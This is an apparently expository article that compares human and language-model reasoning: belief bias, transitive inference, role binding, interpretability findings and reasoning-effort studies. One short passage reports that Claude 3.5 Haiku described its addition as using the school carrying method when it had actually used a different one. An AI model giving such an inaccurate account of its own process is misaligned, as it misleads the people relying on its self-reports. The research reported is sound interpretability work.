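Even if people and models acquired the bias for the same reason, they might produce it by different processes. Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the process inside the models. They took a model's average internal state when it judged arguments valid and subtracted the average when it judged them invalid, which gave a validity vector. They made a plausibility vector the same way, using judgements of whether statements were true. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, and adding or subtracting the plausibility vector could reverse a model's judgement about validity.

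This is good evidence that the models confuse plausibility with validity, and makes it less likely that they merely repeat particular mistakes from their training text. But the vectors remained about as similar when the models wrote out their steps and made far fewer mistakes, so the similarity can't be the only cause of their mistakes. The finding also doesn't show that the human brain mixes plausibility and validity in the same way. One proposal is that a quick judgement of plausibility competes with slower inference in both people and models. Testing it requires evidence about people too.

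Some errors may also be so easy to make that very different systems would make them. Someone who reads "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists" can wrongly conclude that "no artists are chemists" just by keeping the word "no" and joining the first and last groups. People and models both do this, but it is weak evidence that they share a deeper reasoning process. A better test uses problems on which competing explanations predict different mistakes, like Abe and colleagues' rules with negation.

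Researchers can also check whether models and people still make the same errors on new material. Lappin reports that models are good at judging whether one sentence follows from another when the test resembles their training data, but that their performance declines quickly on other kinds of test. If a model stops making human-like errors when the topic or wording changes, but people keep making them, the two probably produced the original errors by different processes.

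The results on "if" are a problem for the simplest version of the imitation theory, because learning from huge amounts of human text evidently isn't enough to make a model interpret a sentence as people do. The people who write that text distinguish promises about money from remarks about pizza, but most of the 25 models didn't do so reliably. GPT-4o kept to standard logic, while GPT-4o-mini treated "if" as "only if", although the same company trained both.

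## Do models and people switch between memory and step-by-step inference?

Competing explanations predict opposite patterns of error in transitive inference, which means concluding "A is over C" from "A is over B" and "B is over C". It works for any relation that orders things, such as being taller, heavier or older.

People seem to have two ways of inferring how things compare. Most of us know that a windmill is larger than a toaster, although we have probably never compared them. But if we hear that Leo is taller than Max, that Owen is taller than Zoe and that Max is taller than Owen, we have to put the statements together to work out that Leo is taller than Zoe. In the preprint *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) use these examples to introduce a theory of when people and networks use each method.

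The debate behind it draws heavily on animal research. Researchers have reported some form of transitive inference in at least 20 species, according to *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*. In the first animal study, squirrel monkeys learned which item to choose from each neighbouring pair in a list of five. They then chose correctly between items they had never seen together, such as the second and fourth, about as often as four-year-old children.

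*Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes two ways the monkeys might compare items. They might go through the learned pairs one by one until they reach an answer, in which case they should make more mistakes on items that are further apart. Or they might arrange the items along a mental line during training, in which case items further apart should be easier to compare, like distant marks on a ruler. Animals generally do better when the items are further apart, a result known as the symbolic distance effect, which favours the second explanation.

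But a line learned over many trials can't help anyone compare Leo and Zoe. *Inferior parietal cortex represents relational structures for explicit transitive inference* cites work suggesting that explicit, logical transitive inference in people differs from the implicit kind in both behaviour and brain activity.

### Comparing ranks and chaining premises

Russin and colleagues call the use of a learned line the geometric strategy. The learner slowly learns a rank for each item, then answers any question by comparing two ranks. This takes one step however far apart the items are, but it works only for familiar items.

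In the algebraic strategy, the learner chains premises given in context. It starts from one of the two items, uses a premise to move to a neighbour, and repeats this until it reaches the other item. If it reaches the end of the order first, the other item must lie in the opposite direction. This strategy works for items that are new to the learner, but it takes more steps when the two items are further apart.

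A small calculation, with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows why the strategies predict opposite results. Suppose a learner remembers each item's rank with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two ranks then has an error with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. If d is the distance between the items, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell-shaped normal distribution that lies below x, then

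P(correct) = Φ(d / √2)

For chaining, suppose that each inference combining two relations succeeds nine times in ten, and that the learner tosses a coin if any of them fails. Neighbouring items need no such inference, because a premise gives the answer directly, and items at distance d need d − 1. So

P(correct) = 0.9^(d − 1) + ½ × [1 − 0.9^(d − 1)]

| Distance | Comparing ranks | Chaining premises |
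|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 95% |
| 3 | 98% | 90% |

Russin and colleagues make slightly different assumptions. They apply a single error, with a standard deviation of 3, to the difference in ranks. They also give the learner a random limit of one to five steps, and it guesses when it reaches the limit without finishing the chain. Their two curves also slope in opposite directions.

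### Familiar and new orders

To test this in people, the researchers analysed data from 40 participants who had learned some aliens' preferences among seven pictured objects. The participants trained on 100 questions with feedback, each comparing two objects that were next to each other in the aliens' order of preference. In a memory test, they compared the same seven objects with all clues covered. In a context test, they compared new objects while a row of clues, in scrambled order, showed every neighbouring pair.

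Accuracy rose with distance in the memory test and fell with distance in the context test. The study's statistical models put a typical participant's accuracy at about 74% for distance one and 92% for distance six in the memory test, and at about 94% and 70% in the context test. Response times also fit this pattern. In the context test, people took about five seconds to compare neighbours and 15 seconds for the most distant pair. In the memory test, they took between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds for every pair, with no clear effect of distance.

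Only 22 of the 40 people individually showed both trends in accuracy. Each person answered 40 questions per test, so chance could hide a real trend, but some people may have used other methods. Response times were more consistent. In the context test, 39 of the 40 people slowed down as distance increased.

Small transformers showed both accuracy trends too, though their training made this likely. Russin and colleagues first taught them to write out chains of premises, to give them something like an adult's experience of reasoning in steps, and then trained them on one fixed order. The results also depended on what the networks wrote. Distant pairs needed more steps with three of the four methods tested for writing out steps, but slightly fewer with the fourth, in which the networks wrote each newly inferred relation instead of copying the premises.

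A network also doesn't have to chain premises just because they are in its prompt. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to answer immediately about a new order of items in each prompt. Networks trained only on neighbouring pairs learned to find the matching pair and copy its answer, and didn't make transitive inferences. Networks first trained to fit linear relationships between numbers did make them, and were more accurate when the items were further apart in the order. They seem to have used the prompt to arrange the items along a line. A distance effect like this is evidence about how a network compares items, but not about whether it learned their order in training or from the prompt.

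Language models are a better test of whether the two patterns arise without special training. Russin and colleagues tested 22 downloadable models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The memory test used real rankings, such as countries by population, and the context test gave ten height comparisons between people with common names. Of the 18 models that beat chance on the real rankings, 15 became more accurate with distance in the memory test and less accurate with distance in the context test.

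The researchers also let the models write out their reasoning and measured how many tokens each needed to reach 90% of its best accuracy. Of the 19 models with usable results, 18 needed more tokens for the new relations than for the familiar ones, and the number they needed for the new relations grew with distance.

These token counts are better evidence of chaining than the accuracy results, because the accuracy results came from models that answered in one token, without writing out a chain first. The researchers suggest, as one possible explanation, that mistakes on distant pairs may occur because a model can't combine many premises within a fixed number of layers. When two models wrote out their reasoning, both made at least 90% of the required inferences within 512 tokens at every distance.

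Accuracy rose on familiar rankings partly because the researchers spaced the items so that one model, Qwen3-32B, would find neighbours nearly impossible to tell apart and the most distant pairs easy. A model that has read the populations of Spain and Belgium can also compare them without transitive inference. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) avoided this problem by training small transformers only on neighbouring pairs from a hidden order. The transformers' internal representations still lined up by rank, and they were more confident about distant pairs even when they got every pair right.

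### When the premises contradict what people know

A person who knows the usual weights of animals and reads statements comparing them can answer from memory or infer the answer step by step from the statements. In a second experiment, Russin and colleagues gave 99 people eight statements, such as "The horse is heavier than the dog", which together put nine animals in order. The participants had to say which of two animals was heavier according to the statements. For 49 people the statements were true, and for the other 50 the animals' order was shuffled.

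Accuracy rose with distance when the statements were true and fell when they were shuffled. The median response time was 1.9 seconds with true statements and 10.3 seconds with shuffled ones. Nobody can read and combine eight statements in two seconds, so many people in the group with true statements must have relied on what they already knew. People in that group were also much more likely to report doing so.

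Knowledge of real animals still interfered when the statements were shuffled. Half the correct answers in that group happened to match the real world. For neighbouring animals, people got 95% of questions right when the answer matched the real world and 76% when it didn't. At greater distances, the figures were 83–87% and 56–61%. The researchers excluded 17 people from this group, and one from the other, for answering no better than chance, but the main results held when those people were included.

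Language models showed similar interference. The researchers told the models to use only the comparisons in the prompt, but in 81 of 110 combinations of model and ranking, the models' immediate answers were more accurate when the comparisons were true than when they were reversed. Longer reasoning improved accuracy on the reversed comparisons in 98 of the 110 combinations.

Writing out the steps didn't always stop models from using memorized facts. In one problem, the prompt reversed the order of US states by population, and the question was whether New York was larger than Alabama. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct built two correct chains of states, then joined them with the statement that Texas was larger than Kansas. This is true in reality but contradicted the order in the prompt, so the model reached the wrong answer.

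Russin and colleagues propose that competition between the same two strategies causes belief bias in syllogisms. This would explain why the bias shrinks when models write out their reasoning and grows when people have to hurry. But they acknowledge that people show belief bias even when they take their time and reason aloud, so content can also interfere with the steps. The proposal also extends the theory well beyond the evidence, because all the experiments used transitive inference. Heights and weights can be placed on a line, but it is much less clear what ranks a person would compare when judging an argument about artists and bakers.

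### Disabling one strategy at a time

If the strategies depend on different parts of a network, it should be possible to disable one without damaging the other. Russin and colleagues tried this with causal interventions on their small transformers and on Qwen3-32B. To disable the geometric strategy, they erased the direction in the network's internal vectors that tracked an item's rank in the familiar order. To disable the algebraic strategy, they intervened on attention heads, the components of an attention layer that each select which parts of the text to draw on. They replaced the output of the heads that attended most to the relevant premises with an average output, which removed those heads' information about the particular problem.

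Erasing the rank direction reduced accuracy in the memory test but left accuracy after step-by-step reasoning largely intact. Disabling the heads had the opposite effect. In Qwen3-32B, disabling only 32 of 4,096 heads was enough, while disabling 32 random heads had little effect. The same pattern appeared with populations of countries, cities and US states.

This is the strongest evidence in the preprint, since two separate kinds of damage had opposite effects in the same network. Some other results are less clear. When the researchers reversed the rank direction in the small transformers, the networks' answers reversed too, but Qwen3-32B's answers moved only towards chance, so it probably doesn't encode the rankings along that direction alone. In the small transformers from the first experiment, disabling random heads harmed reasoning about as much as disabling the chosen ones, so reasoning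 in those networks seems to be spread across more heads.

The researchers compare these results with the effects of brain damage. Rats with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory, had trouble with transitive inferences about relations they had learned. People with damage to the prefrontal cortex, which supports working memory, couldn't put names in order when the premises were scrambled. The parallel suggests that brains and networks both separate memory from step-by-step inference. It doesn't show that they use the same operations for either, because damage to a brain region affects much more than one calculation.

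An experiment with midazolam, a drug that temporarily impairs explicit memory, suggests that reasoning in steps may also interfere with learning the order of items along a line. People who took the drug before training later did better on new pairs than people who hadn't, although each group had only 11 people. Russin and colleagues disabled the premise-reading heads in their small transformers while training them on a fixed order, and under most of the training settings they tried, the networks also did better on new pairs. But training with step-by-step reasoning didn't consistently produce worse learning than training without it, which weakens the case that such reasoning competes directly with learning the order.

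### Why success in context can weaken memory

*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, offers an explanation for such competition. In-weight learning stores knowledge by changing a network's weights in response to mistakes. If the network can work out the answers from examples in its prompt, which is in-context learning, it makes few mistakes and stores little in its weights.

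Interfering with a network's attention to the examples it was given made it learn more slowly and make more mistakes, but it remembered more once the examples were gone. People show a similar trade-off. They learn quickly when the material fits in working memory, but retain it less well than people who learned under a heavier load.

Russin, Pavlick and Frank also looked at the order of examples. In an experiment they drew on, people learned where coloured animals belonged on a grid, with colour determining one coordinate and the kind of animal the other. After seeing nine of the 25 combinations, 47 of the 58 people who saw related examples together could place the rest, compared with 36 of the 60 who saw them in random order. A small network trained to learn in context also did better with grouped examples, though the researchers had chosen training tasks that encouraged this. Llama 2 and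 GPT-3.5 are more convincing evidence because they also did better with grouped examples, without any such training.

Whether a learner should memorise at all depends on how often it will need the same knowledge. Russin and colleagues express this as a comparison of costs. Suppose a learner faces Q questions about D different orders, with an average distance of m between the items. If learning an order costs L and each step of inference costs 1, then

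Cost of comparing ranks = L × D + Q

Cost of chaining premises = Q × m

Suppose L is 100 and m is 3. For 500 questions about one order, comparing ranks takes 600 units of work and chaining takes 1,500. If the 500 questions cover 100 orders, comparing ranks takes 10,500 and chaining still takes 1,500. Small transformers behaved roughly as this predicts. They did better on the memory test when a few orders dominated their training, and better on the context test when many orders were equally common. Over a broad range in between, they did well on both.

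Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, found much the same trade-off in people, using a different task. Participants saw a ring of pictures and numbers, with one of the pictures repeated in the middle. The right number was always three places clockwise from that picture in the ring. Participants could either discover this rule or memorise which number went with each picture.

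People who had trained on equally common pictures got 85.7% right with new pictures, where only the rule could help, but about 7% right when they had to rely on memory. People whose training had repeated a few pictures very often got 17% right with new pictures and 97.4% right when they had to rely on memory. Guessing would give about 10%. Transformers switched between the two strategies at about the same level of repetition as people, and both could learn both strategies from a suitable mixture of varied and repeated examples. People also benefited when the varied examples came early in training, but transformers did not.

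## What happens inside a network when it draws an inference?

To chain premises, a network has to keep track of which item has which role. "Leo is taller than Max" and "Max is taller than Leo" contain the same words but support opposite conclusions. Adding the words' vectors, the simplest way to combine them, loses this difference. If "cats" is (1, 2), "chase" is (0, 1) and "dogs" is (3, 1), then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both add up to (4, 4).

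The binding problem is how to represent which word fills which role in a sentence. Cognitive scientists usually ask how the brain solves it. A network could have a separate vector for each word in each position, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". But with 10,000 nouns and 20 grammatical positions, it would need 200,000 vectors, and nothing would connect the two vectors for cats. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised the same objection in 1988 to having separate units for John as lover and John as loved.

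### Binding words to roles

The network that Smolensky proposed solves the binding problem by giving roles and their fillers separate vectors. Its method, the tensor product representation, combines each filler with its role and adds up the results:

Representation = filler₁ ⊗ role₁ + filler₂ ⊗ role₂ + …

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product. Here it multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role and arranges the results in a grid, with one row per filler number and one column per role number.

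Let "cats" be (1, 2) and "dogs" be (3, 1) as before, and let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). Ignoring the verb, the two sentences are:

```
cats chase dogs:   [1  1]  +  [3  −3]  =  [4  −2]
                   [2  2]     [1  −1]     [3   1]

dogs chase cats:   [3  3]  +  [1  −1]  =  [4   2]
                   [1  1]     [2  −2]     [3  −1]
```

The left column of both totals is (4, 3), the sum of "cats" and "dogs". The right column has opposite signs in the two sentences, which records who is chasing whom.

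To read a filler back out, we multiply the grid by a vector that gives 1 when multiplied by the role we want and 0 when multiplied by the other role. For the subject this is (½, ½), since ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 and ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. For "cats chase dogs", it gives

Top row: 4 × ½ + (−2) × ½ = 1

Bottom row: 3 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 2

The answer is (1, 2), or "cats". Applying the same vector to the other grid gives (3, 1), or "dogs". Zhang and McCoy (2026) explain in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that every role has a suitable vector if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning no role vector is a combination of the others.

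With 10,000 nouns and 20 positions, this method needs 10,020 vectors instead of the 200,000 needed to give each noun a separate vector for each position. A new noun needs only one new vector to fill any position.

### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, Thomas McCoy, Paul Soulos, Tal Linzen and Smolensky used a method called DISCOVER to test whether ordinary networks learn to represent structure in this way without being designed to.

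The researchers first decide which fillers and roles to look for. They then train a formula to reproduce the network's own vectors as closely as possible:

Network's vector ≈ W × (filler₁ ⊗ role₁ + filler₂ ⊗ role₂ + …) + b

Training sets the filler and role vectors, along with W and b, which stretch, rotate and shift the result to fit the network. The researchers then replace the network's original vectors with the formula's. If the network still gives the right answers, the formula has captured the information the network needs.

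The first tests used small networks that reversed lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. When the roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, the formula worked at least 99.98% of the time in all ten copies of one network. A formula that gave every letter the same role, and so ignored order, did very badly on these networks. It worked well only for networks that sorted letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. The formula's success is informative because it can't fit just anything.

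McCoy and his co-authors then tested seven language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. They looked at the vector for the full stop after a list or sentence, which contains information about the words before it. They trained a separate program to reconstruct the sentence from this vector, then gave the program the formula's version of the vector instead. It could still reconstruct every simple sentence of the form "The spy helped the poet". But this didn't show that the language models themselves used the information.

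The researchers studied GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in four domains: arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. The model solved problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, drew conclusions from syllogisms, predicted the output of short programs, and rewrote sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. When the researchers replaced the model's vectors for the whole problem in all 25 layers, average accuracy fell most in arithmetic, by 2.36 percentage points.

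This result is impressive, but it compares only the number of right answers. GPT-OSS got 76% of the syllogisms right by itself. With the formula's vectors, it could get about as many right but miss different ones, so we can't tell from this result whether the formula captures the source of the model's mistakes.

The most successful formula also worked partly because of the roles the researchers chose, such as "adjective describing the object" and "second letter in list x", which they assigned using their own knowledge of grammar and programming. GPT-OSS had to determine which noun an adjective described without being given these roles, and the formula doesn't explain how it did so.

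A successful set of roles may also be richer than the one the network uses. For example, roles that count from both ends of a list can always reproduce a network that counts only from the left. And the formula leaves out part of what the vectors contain. When Zhang and McCoy fitted similar formulas to simple sentences, the formulas explained over 90% of the variation in models built to represent text as vectors, but in ordinary language models they were guaranteed to explain only a little over 60%. The rest might be irrelevant to the task or might include something relevant that role-filler formulas miss.

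### Moving a word to another role

If GPT-OSS relies on roles, changing a word's role inside the model should change its answer to match. McCoy and colleagues gave it sentences such as "The economists stopped the polite tourists". They subtracted the formula's vector for "polite" describing the object and added the one for "polite" describing the subject. GPT-OSS then usually responded as if the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

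| What the researchers moved | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Two numbers in a calculation, swapping places | 97.8% |
| A letter, from one list to another in a program | 95.0% |
| An adjective | 98.0% |
| A prepositional phrase, such as "near the gardener" | 89.2% |
| A relative clause, such as "who advised the reporter" | 95.8% |

The average across all 31 types of edit, including those that replaced one word with another, was 90.3%. Some types not in the table must therefore have failed more often than most of those in it.

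The edits might have changed only a word's position in the sequence, not its grammatical role. The researchers tested this with pairs of sentences. Moving "popular" from the tutor to the librarian takes it from the fifth word to the eighth in both "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", but the grammatical change is different in each. If only position mattered, an edit designed for one sentence should have worked on the other.

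The edits worked at least 94% of the time on the sentences they were designed for. They worked on the other sentence at most 7% of the time with prepositional phrases like these, but up to 61% of the time with relative clauses. GPT-OSS therefore seems to represent grammatical roles, but not always separately from word order.

The researchers also tested whether the model combines words and roles systematically. They trained the formula without certain pairs, such as "scientist" as a subject, and tested it on sentences that contained them. The formula could succeed only if the model's representation of "scientist" as a subject followed from how it represented "scientist" in other roles and other words as subjects. On every task except arithmetic, the formula did much better than it would have by guessing which word went in which position. Arithmetic may have been harder because there were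 so few digits to learn from and the researchers had removed several from each position.

Only the formula's training excluded these pairs, so GPT-OSS may have encountered "scientist" as a subject many times. The test shows that the model represents familiar combinations systematically, but not that it can handle combinations it has never encountered, which the networks trained on "jump" and "hedgehog" failed to do.

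### From Dallas to Austin

A formula for a network's vectors describes the information the network has, but not the steps it takes to reach a conclusion. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather rather than explaining how feathers grow. To study those steps, researchers have to follow information from one layer to the next.

Lindsey and colleagues studied a two-step inference in Claude 3.5 Haiku by asking it to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model might have memorised a direct connection between Dallas and Austin, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas. To find out, the researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make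 "Austin" more likely.

The researchers then suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California, which they had found with another prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, because nothing in the prompt mentioned California. But the trace also contained a weaker route that led directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine inference with memorised association in a single answer.

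Many people would also think of Texas first, but this resemblance is limited. A person and a network might both go from Dallas to Texas to Austin yet retrieve each fact differently.

Asking a model how it reached an answer can produce a false account. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it had added 36 and 59 by the school method of carrying the 1, but it had used a different method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the addition without such guidance.

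### Attention heads that follow a rule

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studies an inference simple enough that the researchers could propose a complete sequence of operations for it. They gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern and asked it to finish a third. With invented words, a problem might be "dax wug dax, lep fim lep, mip zop ...". The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "mip". If the pattern were ABB, the answer would be "zop". Psychologists have used such patterns to argue that people, including seven-month-old infants, think with symbols, because the rule works whatever the words are.

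Llama3-70B got 95% of these problems right. Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that seemed to do most of the work:

1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads connect the third word of each example to the earlier word that it repeats. They pass on the position of that word, but not the word itself, which marks the third word as an A or a B.
2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the examples to predict whether an A or a B should come next.
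3. In the later layers, retrieval heads find the word that plays this part in the unfinished example.

To test the first two steps, the researchers copied activity from one prompt to another. The first prompt might contain "dax wug dax" and end with "mip zop", so the answer is "mip". The second might contain "wug dax dax" and end with "zop mip", which follows the ABB pattern but has the same answer. Copying activity from the second prompt into the first should change nothing if that activity carries the word "dax" or the answer "mip", but should move the answer towards "zop" if it carries the ABB rule. Copying the activity of the chosen heads moved answers towards those given by the copied rule.

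This is more direct evidence about inference than a formula for representations, because it identifies what happens at each stage. Yang and colleagues also say that reasoning in large language models depends on such mechanisms, but that is too broad a conclusion to draw from one model and two patterns. A model might use different methods to judge a syllogism or plan a journey.

In a follow-up, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on nearly the same task. These networks also developed symbol abstraction heads, but they didn't use the other two kinds of head. They stored the two words of the unfinished example in separate parts of the final vector, then rotated the vector if the rule required it, so that the right word ended up in the part that determined the answer. Transformers can therefore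 apply the same rule in different ways, so finding the rule in a network doesn't tell us whether the network applies it as people do.

A network can answer accurately without representing the rule. As soon as each network reached 95% accuracy, Li and Webb altered the part of its activity that distinguished the rule ABA from the rule ABB, and counted how often its answer switched to the one the other rule required. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the answer switched 5% of the time in networks trained on two rules and 95% of the time in networks trained on ten. The networks trained on two rules had found some other way to get the right answers, although many developed a representation of the rule with enough further training.

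In other experiments, more varied training data also made such representations more common. They appeared even in simple networks without attention layers. These results partly meet the demand that Woydt and colleagues drew from the 1988 argument, for a training method that reliably produces systematic networks. But the rules in these experiments covered only three tokens.

### Learning from a single mistake

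Some inferences should change several answers at once. For example, a driver who arrives in a country where people drive on the left doesn't have to relearn each junction separately. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) studied this kind of inference in people and language models.

The task used four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "teq", and the correct response to each was either left or right. Occasionally, without warning, all four answers reversed. Someone who understood the task could make one mistake and then reverse the other three answers, while someone who had learned each answer separately would have to get every word wrong before correcting it. A session counted as "inference present" if the person or model did significantly better than chance on the second word it met after a reversal.

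Zeng and Wang chose sessions in which accuracy rose sharply after one mistake. In those sessions, people got the next word right more than 90% of the time and models about 80%. Much of what they call a striking similarity between the two patterns comes from this selection, which guaranteed a sharp rise in both groups.

They also report that people made this inference more often than the models did. The size of the gap is uncertain, because they kept only 41 of the 58 human sessions, excluding people who scored below 80% overall. The answers reversed every 23.5 trials on average. A person who relearned all four words separately would make about four mistakes each time, which gives a score of

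1 − 4 / 23.5 ≈ 83%

Someone who didn't make the inference could fall below 80% after only a few careless mistakes, while someone who reversed all the answers after one mistake had much more room for error. Excluding people who scored below 80% overall therefore probably removed more people who didn't make the inference than people who did. The models didn't have to meet this cutoff.

The researchers studied the internal activity of 11 open models from the Llama and Qwen families. They trained a simple classifier on activity from two of the words to tell which set of answers applied, then tested it on the other words. It was right 75% of the time in sessions without inference and 85% in sessions with it. In the sessions with inference, the internal difference between the two sets of answers was more consistent across words. This would help a model that had just made a mistake on "baf" to change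 its answer for "teq".

To test whether this arrangement helps produce the inference, Zeng and Wang trained models to make it more regular, without training them to predict sequences from the task. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. Training on sequences from the task raised it further, to 76.1%, and also made the arrangement more regular.

These experiments are better evidence than the original correlation, but the first one changed more than the geometry. Its training grouped the model's activity by which set of answers applied, by the response and by the outcome. Some of the improvement might have come from making this information clearer, rather than from arranging it the same way for every word. The change had a large effect in the middle and higher layers, but a small and statistically insignificant effect in the lower ones.

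### Is this a symbol system after all?

Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept nearly all of these findings as cases of a network implementing a symbol system, since such a system contains variables, roles and rules.

McCoy and colleagues prefer a position between the two sides of the old debate. They think symbols help explain how networks work, but that networks only approximate a symbol system. As evidence, they note that their edits succeeded 90.3% of the time on average, whereas edits to a true symbol system should always work.

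The failures could be due to the formula, which weakens this evidence. If the researchers chose slightly wrong roles, their edits would sometimes fail even in a network that followed its own rules perfectly. A second result supports their view better. The program that reconstructed complex sentences from the full stop in GPT-OSS got 71% right with the model's own vectors and 96% with the formula's, although the researchers had trained it only on the model's. The program seems to have learned a structure that the model's vectors contain only approximately.

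A defender of the classical view could reply that brains are noisy too, and that a symbol system with noise is still a symbol system. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the disagreement partly about terminology. The substantive question is whether the deviations are just errors or do something useful. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the deviations may help networks combine strict rules with the looser patterns of ordinary language, which no known symbolic program handles as well, but they haven't tested this.

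The findings count against the idea that a system must have symbols built in from the start, since these networks acquired their structure in training. They are weaker evidence about how people acquire such structure. Language models are trained on vastly more words than any child hears, and people wrote much of that text. If people think in symbols, the models may have learned some of that structure from their writing.

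### What is known about the brain

Nobody has shown how the brain solves the binding problem. McCoy and colleagues raise the possibility that it uses tensor products, but say that only tests on brain recordings could support a strong claim. They do mention a similarity between the mind and the small networks that reversed lists. Roles that record position from both ends worked best for those networks, and research on people who had lost some of their ability to spell suggests that the mind records a letter's position in a word the same way. But this is weak evidence of a shared method, because counting from both ends is a good way to keep track of a list.

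The evidence about the hippocampus is more direct. Zeng and Wang based their work on a 2024 experiment by Courellis and colleagues, who recorded from neurons in the human hippocampus during a similar task. When people inferred that the answers had reversed, the activity of these neurons distinguished the two sets of answers in a way that carried over from one stimulus to another. Zeng and Wang found a similar arrangement in language models, but they didn't record brain activity themselves. They compared their models with the people in the 2024 experiment, who did a different version of the task.

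The timing also differed. In the hippocampus, this arrangement appeared before the next stimulus mainly in sessions where people made the inference. In the models, it was already strong before the next word appeared, even in sessions without inference, where the classifier was right about 90% of the time. Zeng and Wang suggest this is because a model's prompt contains a complete record of the earlier trials, while a person doing the task has to remember them.

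## Does a model's written reasoning resemble human deliberation?

A model's chain of thought is much easier to examine than its internal activity, and it often reads like a person trying one approach, finding a problem with it and trying another. Researchers have asked whether models write more on problems that take people longer, whether they use the same kinds of steps as people, and whether the text accurately describes how the model reached its answer. These questions can have different answers. For example, a model could write more on hard problems even if its words had little to do with how it solved them.

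### Seconds and tokens

De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared how long people took to answer seven kinds of problem with how many tokens reasoning models wrote on the same problems. They counted tokens instead of timing the models because a model's running time depends more on its hardware than on its effort, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models. ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out how one coloured grid changes into another and applies the same change to a new grid, took the most.

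*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the number of tokens DeepSeek-R1 used correlated with the time people took, at 0.97 across seven kinds of problem and at an average of 0.57 among problems of the same kind. The 0.97 is less informative because it rests on only seven points, and arithmetic is so much easier than ARC that many measures of difficulty would put the two in the same order. Among problems of the same kind, token counts account for roughly a third of the variation in people's times (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

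Hu and Wang reused six of the tasks. The number of people behind each set of response times varied a lot:

| Task | Problems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, in digits or in words (two tasks) | 168 | 60 |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 |
| Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Transitive inference | 84 | 310 |
| Intuitive judgements about causes | 144 | 58 |

A longer problem takes people longer to read and may also lead a model to write more, so the two could correlate without any similarity in thinking. Arthur (2026) allowed for this in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. He asked 120 people to read short stories with a gap and choose the better of two explanations for what happened in between. One story went from "Alec works at the renaissance fair" to "They had to make it seem like part of the act," and the right answer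 was that Alec's phone rang during a performance. Each person saw 40 of the 160 stories.

Arthur chose abduction because the form of a deductive problem can reveal how hard it is. A model could learn to write more for certain kinds of syllogism without needing the extra steps, but these stories have no such form for it to recognise.

After he allowed for length, the correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. The strongest model accounted for about 35% of the variation in people's times that any predictor could have explained, given the noise. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, scored 0.20 when told to think step by step, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.33. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that training in reasoning produces the match.

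People and models also tended to fail on the same stories. People got 82.5% right on the stories that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly and 47.8% on those it got wrong. Arthur argues that a model that had memorised the answers would not make such errors. This is reasonable, but people did no better on the second group than guessing, which would give 50%. Some of those stories may have two good explanations, so some of the shared errors could be faults in the answer key.

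Human response times don't always correspond to the number of tokens a model generates. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested people and models on invented words and found no general correspondence between the two, although OpenAI's o4-mini showed some positive correlations. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that DeepSeek-R1 uses more tokens on complex tasks but sometimes reasons excessively about simple ones. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes cases where models wrote more on the easier task but did worse.

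### Is the extra text just a habit?

Vankov and colleagues objected that models may simply have learned how much to write. According to Hu and Wang, Vankov's group changed the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B and found almost no change in accuracy on five of six tasks. The model also wrote at length about 2 + 2. Marin Dujmović objected that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were not claiming that people and models use the same algorithm.

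Hu and Wang tested whether the effort setting changes how closely a model's token counts match the time people take. The setting made almost no difference in GPT-OSS-120B or a smaller version. They concluded that training fixes how a model divides its effort between problems, and that the setting only limits the total. But the setting barely changed how much the models wrote, especially in arithmetic, so it had little chance to affect the match.

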